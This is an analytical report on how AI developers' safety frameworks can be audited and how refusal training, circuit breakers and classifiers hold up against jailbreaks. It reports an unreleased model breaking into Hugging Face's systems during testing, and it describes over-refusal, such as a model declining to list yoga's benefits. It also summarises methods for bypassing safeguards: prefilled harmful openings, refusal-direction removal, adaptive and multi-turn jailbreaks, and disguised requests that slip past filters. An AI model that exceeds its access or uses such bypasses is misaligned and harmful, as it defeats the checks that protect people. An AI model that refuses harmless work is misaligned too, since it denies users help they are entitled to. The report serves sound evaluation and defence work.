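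Anthropic's "strong argument" is also weaker than it looks in the table, because it is part of a set of industry-wide recommendations that the company does not commit to following unilaterally. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic expects to meet the recommendation continuously but says it cannot guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting. It commits more firmly to maintaining or improving its existing protections, including classifiers, access controls and payments for reported jailbreaks.

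OpenAI requires more detail internally than it promises to publish. For each safeguard, staff must choose a way to measure how well it works and an "efficacy threshold", or pass mark. They then write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, and the remaining risk. For models above the first threshold, called High, OpenAI promises to publish information about its safeguards, possibly redacted or summarised, but does not specifically promise to publish the efficacy thresholds.

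### What an auditor could refute

METR notes that xAI relies heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most of the other companies. Suppose a framework of this kind allows a model to answer at most 2% of restricted requests (an invented figure), and the developer reports that the model answered 12 of 1,000. An auditor with the same model and requests can repeat the test. If the model answers 40 of them, the developer's claim to meet the limit is false.

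A test on plain requests doesn't measure resistance to jailbreaks. The developer also chooses the requests, and an easy set lowers the failure rate. xAI's framework describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", so xAI could skip one of them without necessarily breaching the framework.

Anthropic's promise about its classifiers can be tested without a percentage because the policy requires them to be at least as robust as the company's original Constitutional Classifiers. An auditor with access to both versions could attack them under identical conditions. If the new classifiers failed sooner across enough trials, Anthropic would have broken its promise. However, attackers have improved since the original classifiers appeared. If the originals now fail quickly, new classifiers that fail equally quickly would still pass.

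A related goal in Anthropic's safety roadmap, a public list of what the company calls goals rather than hard commitments, was to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants combined in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal in October 2026, ahead of its January 2027 target. It compared an automated system with bounties run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. Because the goal had a deadline and a named comparison, outsiders could have seen a failure. But it measures how well Anthropic finds jailbreaks, which could improve while its filters still let many through. Anthropic also planned to judge which set of findings was "more substantial in aggregate", and reviewers could disagree about whether ten minor jailbreaks outweigh one universal jailbreak.

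OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" standard is much harder to audit. An auditor with access to internal records could check whether staff wrote the Safeguards Report, set an efficacy threshold for each safeguard and obtained a finding from the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews these decisions. A missing report or threshold would be a clear breach. If all the paperwork exists, the auditor can dispute the group's conclusion but can't prove that it violates the standard, because the framework doesn't state how much remaining risk is too much.

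The group also considers the risk from other companies' models, so safeguards it finds insufficient in March might be sufficient by June because a rival has released a similar model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, objects that the safeguard sections generally state no level of assurance, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That is a little harsh given the internal efficacy thresholds, but it is fair in that outsiders can hold the company to little.

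### Astra and OpenAI's promise to halt

Version 2 has a stricter rule for models at its highest level, Critical. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that an unreleased model, Astra, might have Critical capability in cybersecurity. Another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the response. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold and suspended many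 Astra workloads until they met new security requirements. Some Astra training and evaluations already met them. OpenAI also said it would revise its framework. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold and described stronger safeguards for its release.

OpenAI can argue that it kept its promise, since it stopped a good deal of work and wrote stricter requirements. A critic can reply that the framework requires a halt and OpenAI carried out only a partial pause. The dispute depends on whether the August requirements amounted to a Critical standard. Version 2 does not specify what such a standard must contain, so an auditor could establish which training runs continued and when, but not whether the requirements met the standard. The expected update is simpler to assess, since OpenAI announced it after determining that Astra might be at the Critical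 level.

The August announcement is more specific than the framework about monitoring. Detectors now inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces, and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging something. If staff then can't conclusively rule out a likely breach of a critical security boundary within another 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring is compulsory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as one called Sol. It requires computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models.

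Timestamps could show whether OpenAI meets these time limits, and training records could show whether a run went unmonitored. The second check matters because the model that broke into Hugging Face was not being monitored at all, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Neither check would show how many dangerous actions the detectors miss, since a system that missed nine out of ten could still send every alert on time.

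### Developers who rewrite their own standards

Companies write these frameworks voluntarily, so they can weaken them. The most prominent example is Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026. The previous edition, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. The first version, from 2023, also committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The 2026 version separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

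Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on every developer, so if one pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful companies determine the pace of development and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for. The argument supports an exception for when reckless rivals are close behind, but it is a weaker reason to drop the general promise before then, since the company could have kept the promise and written in the exception.

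Anthropic has retained two conditional promises to delay, both for models that cross its threshold for automated AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if even one competitor has such a model and cannot make that argument. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but nobody could show that it had failed to do so.

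The rewrite continued an earlier move away from fixed numbers. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It also admitted that evaluations in one area were not designed to show the sixfold safety buffer the policy called for. The revised policy extended the interval to six months and replaced the fixed buffer with a more general requirement. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and a rushed test may well be worse than one three days late. But the company could identify the lapses because the policy contained numbers. A lapse of similar size would probably go unnoticed under a duty to make a "strong argument".

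Anthropic replies that specific lists of controls proved "overly rigid" for future models, and that tests chosen in advance may miss new risks. To give others more ways to object, it must now publish Risk Reports and explain why the benefits justify the risks. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request an outside review. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as dangerous, both the trust and the board must approve the report. These procedures let more people examine the company's reasoning, but they don't restore a limit that it must not cross.

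The threshold for automated research shows that even a numerical standard is hard to keep fixed. Anthropic considers it crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation, or if models could replace all its researchers at competitive cost. It clarified the definition in April 2026 and narrowed it in July to exclude cases in which AI speeds up research but other factors keep the overall rate of progress constant. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected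 from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The declaration came four months after the July change, which makes it unlikely that Anthropic was redefining the threshold purely to avoid it. Even so, Anthropic controlled both the definition and the date on which it applied.

OpenAI had already loosened its own rules in version 2 of its framework. Under the original, it would not release a model that it rated above "medium" risk, as Fortune (2025) reported when version 2 appeared. Version 2 allows the release of more dangerous models with sufficient safeguards. It also lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another developer releases a comparably capable model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards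 more protective than the other developer's. Outsiders could check whether OpenAI announced the change, and perhaps whether its safeguards are still more protective, but OpenAI itself judges the overall risk.

The companies have started to propose stricter arrangements. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI treats a full safety case as an aspiration and is still writing the framework. Anthropic went further in practice on 30 November, when it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause is voluntary, so Anthropic can end it whenever it chooses.

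Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are good enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and place outside evaluators inside the companies. The most useful change to the six-part requirement would be to let someone other than the developer approve the pass mark and any later revision of it.

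## Training the model to refuse

A model that has had only its original training will continue almost any text, including a request for help with a crime. Refusal training teaches it to decline such requests, but the knowledge it picked up earlier stays in its weights, so anyone who bypasses the refusal can still get the model's help.

### How developers train refusals

The simplest method is to collect harmful requests, pair each with a polite refusal, and fine-tune the model to reproduce the refusals. Preference training usually follows. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce answers that get high ratings. Developers also use adversarial training, in which they attack their own model and then train it to refuse the requests that got through. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in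 *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, point out that human ratings can be inconsistent or systematically flawed, and that attackers routinely find new methods that succeed despite adversarial training.

A model trained on ratings has to infer the rule from many examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach the rule directly. OpenAI gives a model a request together with the relevant part of its safety policy, and records the model's reasoning and answer. It then deletes the policy text from the record and fine-tunes the model on the rest, so that the model learns to recall the policy without being shown it. In a final round of reinforcement learning, a second model with access to the policy scores the answers. In one published example, a user writes a request in a simple cipher and forbids the model to print the decoded text. OpenAI's o1 decodes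 the request, works out that the user is trying to trick it, and refuses.

A model trained to reason about a safety policy can still apply it inconsistently. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six small open models on the safety reasoning of larger ones. The small models learned this style of reasoning but kept some unsafe behaviour from before the training. For many of the harmful requests they had failed on, they gave a safe answer in more than half of eight attempts. An attacker can exploit this inconsistency by repeating a request. The largest of the six models had 14 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the biggest systems.

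OpenAI's next method dropped the strict choice between answering and refusing. Its older model o3 answered a technical question about igniting pyrotechnic material, then refused a blunter question that asked for the same information. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, therefore score the answer instead of the apparent intent of the request:

reward = helpfulness × safety

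Both scores run from 0 to 1. A detailed answer to a dangerous question might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, which gives a reward of 0. A bare refusal might earn 0.1, and a general overview that leaves out the dangerous details might earn 0.6 (all three rewards are invented). The model learns to give as much help as the policy allows.

Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5, trained this way, with o3 on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5's share of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher on ambiguous requests and 10 points higher on malicious ones. On a separate set of biology prompts, 14.7% of its unsafe answers carried moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% for o3. The two models differ in many other ways, so these gains can't all be attributed to the training method. In a controlled comparison where only the safety training differed,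 safety improved on ambiguous requests and stayed about the same on malicious ones. Most of these prompts came from ordinary traffic, so the comparison provides little evidence about skilled attackers. The training method also changes what a tester has to measure, because a partial answer is now often the intended result and someone has to decide how much detail is too much.

### Why refusals are easy to get around

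Two studies from 2024 explained much of the weakness. One of them, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), found that safety training acts mainly on the first few words of an answer. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The version without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers started that version's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the harmful share fell to 2.1%, because even a model without safety training tends to continue an apology it has begun.

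Qi and colleagues found that supplying the opening words of a harmful answer raised safety-trained models' rate of harmful answers from near zero to more than 50%. They trace this to the training data. People who write example refusals don't begin with part of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal gets almost no practice at recovering from a harmful opening. Adding examples that begin harmfully and then turn to a refusal made the models more robust to several attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a different approach, training in a staged order, suppressed unsafe text across the whole answer about three times as strongly as a standard preference method did.

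Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied how refusal works inside 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They compared each model's average activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text, on harmful and harmless requests. In each model they found a single direction, a particular pattern of change in those numbers, that controlled refusal. When they erased this direction, the models largely stopped refusing and kept most of their other abilities. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests too, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

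*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) later found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, although steering a model along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. *Minionese* (2026) summarises evidence that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, so a jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful while answering it, which a separate monitor could detect. This separation also confirms that refusal training leaves the model's abilities largely intact, which is why people can remove refusal from downloadable models so easily.

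### Circuit breakers

If a model trained to refuse can still use harmful knowledge, a developer can try to disrupt its internal activity whenever it starts to use that knowledge. Zou, Phan and colleagues did this in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), using two sets of training text. On harmful text, a penalty pushes the model's activations away from their original pattern until they no longer resemble it. On harmless text, another penalty keeps the activations close to the original. The model is meant to work normally but break down partway into a harmful answer, whatever the prompt.

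In the first results, the average attack success rate on Llama-3-8B fell from 38.1% to 3.8% across plain requests and nine kinds of attack, with almost no loss of general ability. Supplying the start of a harmful answer, which exploits the weakness Qi and colleagues described, worked 3.3% of the time, down from 84.9%.

A month later, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) reported that an improved version of one of the original attacks succeeded 100% of the time against both published models. The original version had succeeded 15.7% and 9.6% of the time. The attack alters the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, so it needs access to the weights. This makes it a realistic threat to open-weight models but little threat to hosted ones. Newer defences have not solved the problem. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that such attacks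 essentially always succeed against all the methods it compares, unless the tester restricts them.

Hosted models were also vulnerable to jailbreaks carried out over a whole conversation. Researchers had tested defences mainly against single messages. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) found that expert attackers who could hold a conversation did markedly better against four defences than automated attacks did. The study collected 537 successful jailbreak conversations.

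### Adaptive attacks and the models of 2026

Nasr and colleagues then attacked circuit breakers with ordinary text and succeeded on every harmful behaviour they tried. Their study of 12 defences used four kinds of attack. The first uses gradients to calculate which changes to a prompt make a harmful answer more likely. The second trains a language model to write better attacks by rewarding it for progress, and the third alters promising prompts and keeps the best. The fourth was an online competition with more than 500 people.

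The researchers picked whichever attack seemed most likely to work against each defence. The reward-trained attacker broke circuit breakers. StruQ and MetaSecAlign, two other defences trained into the model, are meant to stop it from following instructions hidden in material it reads. Attacks succeeded against StruQ in every case and against MetaSecAlign 96% of the time, compared with a previously reported 2%. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers collectively succeeded every time.

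These rates are for whole searches, each with many prompts, so they don't mean that nearly every prompt worked. The pooled results of 500 people are also weak evidence of what one of them could do. But the study does show that training against a fixed collection of attacks doesn't protect a model from new ones. Nasr and colleagues compare this to image recognition, where adversarial training made models meaningfully more robust only when researchers searched for new attacks throughout training.

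The cost of jailbreaking current hosted models varies widely. In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four of them and estimated what an attacker would pay to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost at $58 for Grok 4.5, and the technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts it at about $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one with its toolkit would cost more than $14,000. These estimates assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

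Newer models still fail occasionally. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports that a single jailbreak attempt has a 1.4% chance of getting help with chemical weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance from Gemini 4 Neon, both tested in November 2026. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once after about 50 tries on the first model and 12 on the second.

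Neither set of results measures the effect of refusal training alone. FAR.AI tested whole systems, including any filters and monitors the developer runs around the model, and credits the strongest results to more than a year of investment in layered defences. A low break rate for a hosted model is therefore poor evidence that its refusals are strong.

### Over-refusal and fixed lists of prompts

To measure over-refusal, testers send harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, and count the refusals. XSTest is an established set of such requests. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) included it among five benchmarks run on 24 models. OpenAI plotted o1's XSTest results against its jailbreak resistance and found that o1 improved on earlier models in both.

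Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines both kinds of test in one index, published on 1 December. The index averages the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. A single score is convenient for buyers, but a regulator needs both rates, because a very high refusal rate can offset a good deal of over-refusal in the average.

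Testers also have to know what data the developer trained on. Zou and colleagues included XSTest in the harmless text they used to train their circuit-breaker models, so a good XSTest score from those models would be weak evidence that they answer other harmless requests.

The same problem affects fixed lists of harmful prompts, and the o3 example shows how a change of wording can turn a refusal into an answer. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break. Results also depend on the format of the attack. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, compared attacks in a single message with attacks spread over several. The success rates differed by 55 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro, and by 35 points in the opposite direction for Nova Lite. A 99% refusal rate on a fixed list shows that the model recognises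 plain requests like those on the list, which is useful, but it is weak evidence of how well the model resists attacks.

### MLCommons' Resilience Gap

The industry consortium MLCommons measures how much a model's behaviour worsens under attack. Testers send a set of harmful prompts as they are, rewrite the same prompts with known jailbreak techniques, and judge both sets of answers by the same standard. The result is the Resilience Gap:

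Resilience Gap = share of safe answers without attack − share of safe answers under attack

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of eight open-weight models with and without jailbreak attacks, using 264 prompts across 11 kinds of harm. Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The gap averaged about 21 points for the three smaller models. If every model counts equally, it must have averaged roughly zero for the five larger ones. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it.

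A negative gap may mean that a model resists attacks well, but Maple and colleagues suggest it could also mean that the model failed to understand the rewritten prompt, or refused because the prompt looked like a jailbreak, regardless of what it asked for. Their automated judges also tended to label safe answers as unsafe. An earlier version, MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, reported an average drop of 19.81 points across 39 text models, but the models and methods differed too much for the smaller new figure to be evidence of progress.

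A model can have a larger gap between its safety rates with and without attack and still be the safer model. One that answers safely 60% of the time without attack and 58% under attack has a gap of 2 points, while one that drops from 99% to 90% has a gap of 9 points but is far safer in both conditions. A requirement should therefore limit unsafe answers under attack and use the gap only to help explain the result. The benchmark also leaves out conversations, new attacks and attackers who adapt. MLCommons keeps its attack prompts secret but lets authorised auditors inspect the evidence.

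### What a developer can claim for refusal training

Refusal training alone can support, at most, roughly the claim that customers of a hosted model who ask directly or copy a published jailbreak will rarely get help with the listed behaviour, and that a skilled attacker will need at least a stated number of hours to find a universal jailbreak. The evidence gives no reason to expect that number to be large. To check the claim, the developer has to switch off the external filters for the testers, because a test with the filters on can support a claim only about the whole system. The testers then attack the model using published jailbreaks, adaptive software and long conversations led by skilled people. They repeat requests that the model refuses, grade partial answers, and measure over-refusal on harmless prompts that the developer has never seen.

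For an open-weight model, the claim is that the model refuses direct requests and resists a stated set of known jailbreaks, and it covers only people who run the model as released. Testers should run the model on their own machines without filters, as Artificial Analysis does. They should also remove the developer's default instructions, since any user can. Arditi and colleagues found that a Llama-2 model with its refusal direction removed gave harmful answers 22.6% of the time with those instructions and 79.9% without them. A developer who claims that refusals survive changes to the weights needs a fine-tuning test, which ordinary refusal training fails badly. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six small updates to the weights.

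## Classifiers that screen requests and answers

A classifier is a second model, usually a smaller one, that reads requests and answers and estimates how likely they are to be harmful. An attacker who gets the main model to comply still has to get both the request and the answer past the classifier.

### From a written policy to a blocked answer

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds these filters. Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a plain-English list of restricted and permitted subjects. For chemical weapons, the restricted subjects include purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted ones include explaining high-school chemistry. Listing permitted subjects reduces over-refusal because it shows the classifier where the boundary lies.

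A helpful-only model then writes requests and answers for every category on both lists. Software translates and paraphrases them and wraps them in known jailbreaks, and another model generates new attacks. The developer adds a large amount of harmless text and fine-tunes a language model to distinguish harmful text from harmless text. When a new threat appears, the developer can rewrite the constitution and generate new training data from it.

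Anthropic's first system had two classifiers, one for the request and one for the answer. The answer classifier ran as the main model produced its answer, and after every token it updated its estimate of whether the complete answer would be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system stopped the answer. The user had already seen the text up to that point, so the classifier had to trigger before the dangerous details appeared.

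The developer chooses the threshold. If scores run from 0 to 1, a threshold of 0.9 might stop only blatant requests, while 0.3 would stop more of the harmful requests but also more innocent ones. A detection rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold. Sharma and colleagues looked for the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping refusals of ordinary prompts under fixed limits.

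The developer also chooses whether the system then blocks the exchange, sends the request to a weaker model, or passes it to a person or a more powerful model for review.

### Two systems behind the first results

The best-known figures for Constitutional Classifiers come from two systems. The first was a prototype that Anthropic invited 405 people to attack, of whom about 183 actively took part. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the prototype to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail a helpful-only model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which was too much for a commercial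 product.

The second system, which covered only chemical weapons, used smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted subjects and new thresholds. In automated tests, kinds of jailbreak left out of its training data succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and less than 5% of the time with them. The refusal rate for ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computation needed to run the model rose by 23.7%. People spent the thousands of hours attacking the prototype, so those hours are not evidence that the second system is robust. A regulator who receives a strong robustness result and a low refusal rate should ask whether both came from the same version of the system.

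A smaller comparison measured the effects of the classifiers and refusal training separately. On a sample of prompts from the bounty programme, attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a helpful-only model and 14% against one trained to refuse. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and using both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. The starting rate is low, probably because many participants had reworded the questions so much that the answers were no longer dangerous.

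That rewording exposed a weakness in the test. The participants who scored best mostly exploited the automated grading, either by asking for something innocuous that earned some of the same points or by getting very long answers that earned points for their length. One report did seem to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a programming error that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged a problem, which a test of the classifier alone would have missed.

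### Probes and cascades

Anthropic later found two kinds of attack that got past its dual-classifier design. One scattered a harmful request through a long harmless text, and the other disguised the answer so that it looked innocent to a filter that could not see the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded in *Constitutional Classifiers++* with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. These attacks also make the model less useful to the attacker. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a test of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. The researchers worried about the gap between those two figures because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

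The exchange classifier took about 50% more compute to run than the old pair. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues used a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier reads everything and passes whatever looks suspicious to a more compute-intensive one. The first classifier can raise many false alarms without inconveniencing users, because a flag at this stage only triggers a closer look.

In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple formula that turns activations the main model already computes into a harmfulness score. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion arithmetic operations per token, while a probe needs 377,000. One odd word can make a probe's score jump, so Cunningham and colleagues trained it on averages over 16 tokens. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the final score is a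 weighted average of the two scores.

The table gives their results for all four designs. A "serious jailbreak" got the model to answer at least six of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
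| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large and easy to verify, but the gain in robustness is less certain because testers found so few serious jailbreaks. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The designs also guarded different models, and the questions and rewards changed partway through the series.

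Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design, and their one serious jailbreak took 30 hours to find. Cunningham and colleagues report that nobody found a universal jailbreak, which they define as one that gets answers to all eight questions. The serious jailbreak must therefore have got answers to six or seven. In a footnote, they also define a universal jailbreak as one that works consistently on "a majority of target queries", and the serious jailbreak might well meet that definition. FAR.AI's cut-off is more than three-quarters of requests, so seven answers out of eight would qualify but six would not. A requirement that forbids universal jailbreaks has to specify how many questions a jailbreak must get answered, and in how much detail, to count as universal.

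According to another footnote, the paid participants found no universal jailbreak for the cascade without a probe, but experts outside the bounty programme did, using substantial effort and automated tools. An unclaimed bounty therefore doesn't show that a system has no universal jailbreak, only that the participants didn't find one.

### Why most flagged requests are harmless

Very few people ask a chatbot for help with weapons, so even an accurate classifier mostly flags innocent requests. Suppose 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, and the classifier detects 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Among 10 million requests, 100 are harmful and the classifier catches 95 of them. It also flags about 10,000 of the harmless ones. The general formula is:

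share of flags that are correct = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of requests that are harmful, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. In the example the result is 0.94%, so fewer than 1 flagged request in 100 is harmful. Halving the false-alarm rate to 0.05% raises this only to about 1.9%. For half the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than about 1 harmless request in 105,000.

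These numbers limit what a developer can do with a flag. Sending 10,000 harmless requests out of 10 million to a slightly weaker model does little damage, but banning 10,000 customers to stop 95 offenders would be hard to defend. If a second classifier keeps 95% of the true alarms and dismisses 99% of the false ones, about 90 true and 100 false alarms remain, few enough for a person to review. This works only if the second classifier can recognize the harmless requests that the first one flagged by mistake.

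Counting repeated flags on one account also helps, but less than it would if false alarms occurred at random. In that case, only about 0.5% of harmless customers who send 100 requests would collect two or more. In practice, the same few people keep triggering the filter because their ordinary questions resemble the restricted ones, as a virologist's do. Sharma and colleagues saw a more noticeable rise in refusals on chemistry questions than on general traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues' probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their separate classifiers did. An over-refusal limit of 0.05% of all traffic could therefore permit a filter that is close to useless for biologists. There should be a second limit for legitimate users of the restricted subject.

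### The safety margin

A developer can also block harmless requests on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains this "safety margin" for cybersecurity. On a scale from clearly safe to clearly dangerous requests, Anthropic starts blocking among those that are probably benign, before the point where danger begins, so a request must look very clearly safe to get through.

The margin blocks dangerous requests that the classifier underrates. It also limits small jailbreaks: if a trick makes requests look only slightly safer than they are, the attacker gets answers only to harmless requests that the margin would otherwise block. The margin does not stop a universal jailbreak. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, and judged every jailbreak reported by the end of June 2026 to be minor. After one of these jailbreaks, it retrained the classifier,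 which now blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but interrupts routine coding more often.

This makes tests harder to score. If every bypass counts as a failure, the developer scores worse for being cautious and could improve its score by shrinking the margin. If bypasses inside the margin don't count, the developer can claim after the test that any embarrassing bypass fell inside it. Publishing the margin's boundary before the test avoids both problems.

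Anthropic has gone some way towards this for cybersecurity by sorting requests into four groups. The classifiers are meant to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, which attackers and professional testers both do. They also block a large fraction of low-risk dual uses as part of the margin. Benign work such as debugging should pass. Searching for software vulnerabilities counts as high-risk if other widely available models could not find them, and otherwise as low-risk. A bypass that was serious in June may therefore be minor by December because a competitor has released a better model, so the test needs a dated list of comparison models.

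*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because its assessments showed that Fable 5 could significantly help somebody develop a biological weapon. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone else. Anthropic then rewrote the constitution with detailed exceptions for benign uses, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In August 2026 it reported that biology requests now triggered about 85% fewer "fallbacks", in which a less capable model, Opus 5, answers instead. Questions about lab results or symptoms should mostly reach Fable 5, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still don't. Anthropic wants to serve professional researchers through vetted access.

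The 85% figure measures convenience. Anthropic also checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but gave no detection rate from before or after the change, so an outsider can't tell whether the improvement weakened protection. Because the arrangement falls back to a second model, Opus 5, it is only as safe as that model is when an attacker jailbreaks it, so testers should attack Opus 5 too.

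### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI uses a similar stack. Cunningham and colleagues describe an earlier version in which a fast filter picked out anything related to biology and a more compute-intensive classifier then judged it. Anthropic's first stage looks for jailbreak attempts instead. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's activations. For Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6, OpenAI applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it considers higher-risk and monitors those accounts across conversations. The monitoring should make it harder to spread a harmful task over several chats. OpenAI expects the safeguards to hinder legitimate users more than it ultimately wants.

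Astra also has classifiers that look for unauthorised actions by the model itself. When one pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the system may ask the user to review the action before it continues. This is a sensible response when the model has gone beyond its instructions, but it would not stop a user who wanted the harmful action.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports jailbreak tests on the main model without the production classifiers, which OpenAI says make harmful help much harder to obtain. These tests therefore measure refusal training. In one test, whose format would also suit classifiers well, automated attackers hold long conversations and adapt to the model's answers. For a budget of n attempts, the model passes only if it withstands all n. Repeating this test with the classifiers on would show how much protection they add at each budget.

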